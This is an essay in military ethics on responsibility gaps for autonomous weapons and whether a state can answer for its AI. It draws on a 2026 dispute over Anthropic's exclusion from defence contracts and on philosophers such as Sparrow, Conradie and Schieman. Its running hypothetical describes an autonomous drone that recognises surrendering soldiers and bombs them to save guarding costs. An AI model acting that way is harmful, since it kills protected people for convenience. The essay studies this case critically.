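The appeals court's reasoning resembles Vitoria's. An army can't rely on a fighter who may have scruples in the middle of a battle, and the danger is greater when every copy of an AI system has the same scruples. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports the majority's view that Claude's training could constrain operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. That risk is a good reason to find out before a war what a system will refuse to do, but it doesn't justify wanting a system that refuses nothing, just as the danger of mutiny doesn't justify wanting soldiers who would carry out a massacre.

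The appeals court's ruling may not be final. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The exclusion from defence contracts and the California court's injunction against the other designation both remain in force. In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

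Outside the dispute, Anthropic has also addressed refusal in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which sets out how the model should behave. Anthropic observes that people who seized power illegitimately have usually needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials. It worries that AI could remove this important check by making their cooperation unnecessary. It wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such seizures of power, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

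This passage is close to the argument about mutinies, but it concerns illegitimate power rather than unjust wars. If A's elected government ordered the invasion of B by the proper procedure, it isn't clear that the passage would require Claude to refuse. Anthropic also says that it wrote the constitution for its general models, and that some specialised ones don't fully fit it. Anthropic's rules of 8 October, which NDTV describes, forbid customers to use Claude to build targeting software or to weaponise drones, whatever the war is about.

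Anthropic also couldn't easily tell whether a government was using Claude in an unjust war. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon were purely contractual, that the company had no technical means of enforcing them, and that it couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The people who could see this were inside the Pentagon. Hegseth and Amodei both accepted that the government decides whether to fight.

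## Whether the state can answer for what its AI does

If a state attacks through its AI, it seems the state should answer for any wrong the AI commits. This would be especially useful if nobody else could answer for it. Many philosophers worry that autonomous weapons create responsibility gaps, which are wrongful harms for which we can't fairly hold anybody responsible. Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) gives the best-known argument that they do.

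### Soldiers who have surrendered

Suppose B's soldiers see the drone coming, put down their weapons and wave a white sheet. The drone recognises the surrender but bombs them anyway, because A would have to spare troops to guard them. Sparrow's own example is much like this, and he stipulates that the weapon made no targeting error. If the pilot had done it, she would have committed a war crime. When a machine does it, he considers three candidates for responsibility and rejects each:

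1. The programmers are responsible only if they were negligent. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, and they can't predict everything that a system will do once it learns from experience.
2. The commander accepts a risk when he sends the weapon, as he would if he fired long-range artillery. But a shell doesn't choose its target. The more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame him for its choices.
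3. The machine is responsible only if we could punish it, and Sparrow thinks that punishment has to make someone suffer. If a machine could suffer in a way that moved us to sympathy, we would have to care about its death as we do about a soldier's, and there would be little point in sending it to war instead of him.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child can choose whom to shoot, so the adults who sent him don't fully control what he does, but he is too young to answer for it himself.

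Sparrow concludes that using these weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths in it. If nobody can, he says, we treat our enemies like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why, and if nobody is responsible, there can be no trials for war crimes. He accepts that accidents happen in any war, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

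The state isn't among his candidates.

### What a group can control

The philosopher Conradie argues that such gaps appear partly because we look for a single person who was in control. On the account he uses, someone controls an action if it comes from a process that can recognise reasons, including moral ones, and adjust to at least some of them. This process need not belong to one person. Suppose three men on a beach see ten children drowning. Each man alone could save one child, but two of them together could launch a heavy raft and save all ten. No individual controls whether all ten survive, but the group does, and Conradie would praise the group if it saved them.

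Control can also extend to things nobody checked. A magazine's editor is accountable for the pages she didn't read, as long as she did her job in a way that responded to reasons. Conradie thinks a military organisation can have this kind of oversight of an autonomous system that works within its chain of command. The system is then part of the collective, though it can't be blamed as an individual. He compares it to a psychopath on a committee, who may contribute useful judgments without grasping why moral reasons matter. It is enough that the committee as a whole can respond to those reasons.

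Conradie thinks that if nobody oversees the system, we can blame whoever released it. A commander who released trained attack dogs in an area with no way to supervise them would be responsible if they killed civilians. So he finds no special responsibility gap in either case.

However, Conradie assumes without argument that groups can respond to moral reasons. We also need to know why a state can be responsible if a machine can't, since people designed both. *Intelligent Machines, Collectives, and Moral Responsibility* argues that a machine may choose what to do, but it resembles a secretly manipulated person because its designers settled the beliefs and desires behind the choice. The paper treats collectives as an exception because they depend on human persons.

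This explanation is a problem for the organ view. When A replaced twelve targeting officers with software, the choice of targets seemed to remain A's. But if A can answer for its acts only because the people in it can respond to moral reasons, it can't replace all of them and still answer for what it does. A state might still be able to act after losing much of its capacity to be responsible.

### The army and its suppliers

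Taylor (2021), in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, accepts that individuals are sometimes responsible for what autonomous weapons do, but thinks that in some cases no individual will be. He proposes assigning responsibility to group agents within the military-industrial complex, such as armed forces and arms companies, and to the complex as a whole. He argues that this may close the responsibility gap, or at least reduce the harm it does.

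It is easy to see why he includes the whole complex. The defence ministry might have specified the drone, one company built it, another trained its software, and the army chose its mission. Even if each did its job properly, the drone might still have bombed the surrendering soldiers because of how their work combined. But it is doubtful that the complex is an agent. Its companies compete with each other and answer to different owners, so it looks more like a market than a cabinet. Conradie thinks that a military organisation makes decisions in a unified enough way to be an agent, but that the whole spread of designers, investors, sellers and users does not.

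As the commentary *Who is Responsible for Killer Robots* describes, Taylor replies with List and Pettit's idea that we may hold a group responsible before it is fully an agent, if this will push it to become one. Parents do the same when they hold a young child responsible for something he can't yet understand. The commentary objects that punishment can't guarantee what sort of moral agent will emerge. A ministry and its suppliers might set up a joint committee that is merely good at avoiding fines. Even an excellent committee would not have existed when the soldiers died, so their families still couldn't say it had wronged them.

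Taylor is more pessimistic in a later paper on AI in general. He examines several models of collective responsibility and finds that some don't apply to AI, while the others provide a kind of responsibility that doesn't remove the usual problems of a responsibility gap.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) distinguishes four gaps in responsibility. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision, no public body that explains it to citizens, or nobody with enough awareness, ability or motivation to prevent the harm. State A can do a lot about the last three. It can investigate the strike, publish what it finds, and make an officer responsible for watching for surrenders.

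Blaming A is harder, because Sparrow's standard requires a responsible agent to be able to suffer, and a state can't suffer any more than a drone can. A collectivist could reject this standard and say instead that the drone isn't responsible because it doesn't understand moral reasons. This seems reasonable, but holding A responsible will then be unlike punishing a murderer, and some of the families will think that something is missing.

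### People who share the blame

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls those who think the gap can't be closed "fatalists", and those who think existing institutions can cope with it "deflationists". Wood (2024) is a deflationist. In a reply to Taylor's later paper, he says that in almost all cases one or more people will obviously be responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it.

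Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, tries to show that it isn't unfair to hold a commander responsible for what a military AI does. Sparrow thinks that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. Schieman answers that by this standard no soldier has ever acted autonomously, because soldiers fight for the ends of a political community. In Schieman's view, those who do the killing always share responsibility with those who direct them.

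Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape of a fourteen-year-old girl and murdered her and her family. Green had told a psychiatrist and his battalion commander, among others, that he wanted to kill Iraqis, but the army kept him on duty. Schieman thinks that Green's superiors were to blame for this, and that Green is no less to blame because of it. He compares Green, who was unable or unwilling to distinguish civilians from combatants, to a capable weapon that can't recognize moral considerations. Unlike Green, the weapon can't be blameworthy, so only humans can bear responsibility.

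Schieman therefore wants commanders to restrict such weapons to places and tasks where their limits are unlikely to matter. The US Navy once had a mine called Captor, which released a torpedo when it detected what sounded like a Soviet submarine. It could presumably make mistakes, but the navy could reduce the danger by choosing where to lay it. If a commander should have known that a weapon was unfit for its task, he is responsible even if he didn't know. Schieman replies "so much the worse for fairness" to the complaint that this is unfair.

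That argument is too hasty if the commander really couldn't have known. We may expect commanders to be exceptionally careful, but Sparrow's objection concerns commanders who were exceptionally careful.

Miller (2025) spreads responsibility more widely by treating collective responsibility as the joint responsibility of individuals, not of the group itself. Suppose a soldier reports that a man is burying a bomb, analysts confirm it from a drone's video, a commander gives the order to fire, and an operator obeys. On his account, each is responsible for her own part and, jointly with the others, for the man's death.

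Miller denies that unpredictable weapons create a gap in moral responsibility. Politicians and commanders are responsible for the harm if they deploy these weapons when they know, or should know, that the results are unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators share that responsibility. If nobody is legally responsible for the harm, a state can redesign its institutions so that somebody's role includes that responsibility. Miller would also ban weapons that no human can override, which might include A's drone.

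He allows that courts could hold an institution criminally liable, but only on the basis of its members' joint responsibility. So on his view, if none of A's members is responsible for bombing the soldiers, A isn't either. The collectivist needs a case in which A is responsible even though no individual is.

### Two wrongs at the bridge

The invasion is unlikely to be such a case. A's ministers ordered it because they wanted B's land, and they are equally responsible whether they sent pilots or drones.

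The case closest to a gap in responsibility is the cabinet that ordered an attack every minister opposed, because it voted on the reasons for attacking and not on the attack itself. Pettit claims that we can't hold any member responsible when such a committee's decision goes against all of them. But the ministers accepted this way of voting and could have stopped when they saw the result, so any minister who said nothing seems responsible.

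Ministers might not see the result so clearly if the judgments came from different departments over several years. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a theorem by Braham and van Hees that one person must determine the outcome of this type of decision if the procedure never leaves a responsibility gap and never fragments responsibility. A democratic cabinet therefore can't guarantee avoiding both. This helps the collectivist a little, although people are still responsible when responsibility is fragmented.

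The bombing of the surrendering soldiers is a better test. If the commander knew that the drone ignored white flags, Wood is obviously right. But suppose A's testing office finds that the drone attacks surrendering soldiers about once in 10,000 missions. A commander who launches it once takes a 0.01% risk of such an attack. He resembles McMahan's careful driver, who is responsible for a tiny risk but isn't to blame if an accident happens.

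Now suppose A flies 50,000 missions during the war. It should expect about five such attacks. If the missions are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50,000 ≈ 99.3%.

No commander could have foreseen that his own mission would end in a massacre, but A had enough information to be almost certain that one of the missions would. The testing office knew the error rate, and the operations staff knew the number of missions. Even if nobody multiplied the two numbers, and so nobody in A knew that a massacre was almost certain, a collectivist can say that A should have known.

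Miller could answer that somebody should have done the multiplication. If this was part of the defence minister's job, he is to blame. If it was nobody's job, we can blame the people who organised the ministry badly. But each may have made only a small, understandable mistake, and they may have retired or died long ago, while A still exists and still has the procedures they gave it.

The Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* makes a similar point about the British state and its health service, which knowingly gave patients contaminated products and covered this up. The combined responsibility of the individuals involved may fall short of how appalling the events were. Many philosophers think the state and the health service, as group agents, are culpable too.

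An individualist may suspect that this extra blame only expresses our frustration at finding so little blame elsewhere. Small faults can cause great harm, and when they do, we don't usually conclude that there must have been a bigger fault somewhere. A's failure to put its information together seems a better reason to blame it than the number of people who died.

A might also have done the calculation and flown the missions anyway. If pilots would have committed ten such massacres, using the drones may have been the right decision, and perhaps nobody is to blame for the five that occurred. But A chose a policy that it knew would lead to some massacres, and it owes something to the people it wronged. The case for holding the state responsible is strongest here, because the argument doesn't depend on anyone's guilt.

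### What A would have to do

The International Law Commission's articles require a state that commits a wrongful act to stop it and make full reparation. Reparation means restoring what it can, paying for what it can't restore, and sometimes acknowledging the breach or formally apologising. For the invasion, A would have to withdraw from B and pay for the damage. For the bombing, it could compensate the families, explain what happened and ground the drones until its engineers had fixed them. Conradie adds that a group's wrongdoing can strengthen its duty to improve and change what others owe it.

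Apologies fit the collectivist view well. Suppose a new prime minister of state A, who opposed the war from the start, apologises for the bombing. She has nothing of her own to apologise for, and she can hardly apologise for her predecessor if he isn't sorry, so it is natural to say that A apologises through her.

Whether A does any of this may depend on who wins. Schieman quotes Robert McNamara, who recalled the American general Curtis LeMay, commander of the firebombing of Japanese cities, saying that he and his colleagues would have been prosecuted as war criminals if they had lost. A victorious state can refuse to pay reparations or hand over its generals. Peter Asaro told the Future of Life Institute, "You don't really have liability in war", although the American military could sue a supplier for a bad product. A might therefore recover the price of the drone while the soldiers' families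 receive nothing.

### Who pays

Nearly all of a state's money ultimately comes from its people. If A has 20 million taxpayers, paying $24 million in compensation for the bombing takes an average of $1.20 from each, while paying $60 billion for the invasion takes $3,000, including from those who marched against the war. The payments may also outlast the people who started the war. Until 2022, Iraq paid compensation out of its oil revenue for its 1990 invasion of Kuwait, which many Iraqis were by then too young to remember.

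Conradie replies to this kind of worry by distinguishing sanctions from the burdens they place on other people. When a court imprisons a murderer, his children may lose their only source of income. Nobody is blaming the children, and we don't abolish prisons because of the burden on them. Conradie also limits blame to members who contributed to the decision or failed to prevent it when they could have. Someone who resigns from a committee in protest and then fights its decision is no longer responsible. The citizen who marched against the invasion was probably never part of the relevant group.

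This explains why she isn't to blame, but not why she should pay. The murderer's children suffer a side effect of his punishment, whereas her money is part of the reparation, so calling it a burden rather than a sanction would be little comfort to her.

A better reason is that if A doesn't pay to rebuild the bridge, B's taxpayers will have to, and they had even less to do with the invasion than she did. She could at least vote and protest in A, and she may benefit from its roads and courts. This justifies asking her to contribute, but not leaving her destitute, and A should first collect what it can from the ministers and companies that profited from the war. The argument is weaker if A is a dictatorship, because its citizens had no vote, though B's need is just as great.

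Broad trade sanctions are harder to justify in this way. They hurt opponents of the war without rebuilding anything, so they need a different defence, for instance that they will force A to withdraw. Conradie mentions the sanctions on Iraq, which hurt ordinary people more than the elite, and the later use of "smart" sanctions that target particular people or groups.

### Does blaming the state protect the commander?

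If A accepts responsibility for the bombing, its officials may find it convenient to hold no individual responsible. The ministry could pay the families, announce that the system had failed, and never find out who skipped a test. A commander who had ignored warnings about the drone would keep his job, and the next commander would learn that A takes responsibility for such mistakes.

A state can also shift blame onto its soldiers. *Meaningful human command* (2023) describes how a sane and rational soldier can become a "moral crumple zone" in a complex information environment. She takes the blame when the system around her fails, as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. If A court-martials the duty officer and changes nothing else, it protects the people who gave her a drone she couldn't control.

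The usual reply to the worry about the commander is that he and A can both be responsible, so a commander who ignored the warnings can't defend himself by saying that A did it. If two people hire a killer together, neither can halve her guilt by pointing to the other. Schieman says much the same about Green and his superiors, and Conradie thinks that collective responsibility doesn't exclude individual responsibility. The International Law Commission's articles also leave open whether individuals who act for the state are responsible.

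This reply works for blame but not for compensation, because the families can recover each loss only once. If A pays everything, the commander pays nothing unless A makes him contribute. Punishing him may also depend on A, because B can't try him unless it captures him. If A pays the families but refuses to investigate him, it hasn't fully answered for the bombing.

The immunity that Kutz gives to soldiers who fight lawfully doesn't cover anyone who orders an attack on soldiers who have surrendered. But a commander who carefully checked the drone and told it only to stop B's army from crossing the river gave no such order. A fair court would probably acquit him, and the soldiers' families would have only A to turn to.
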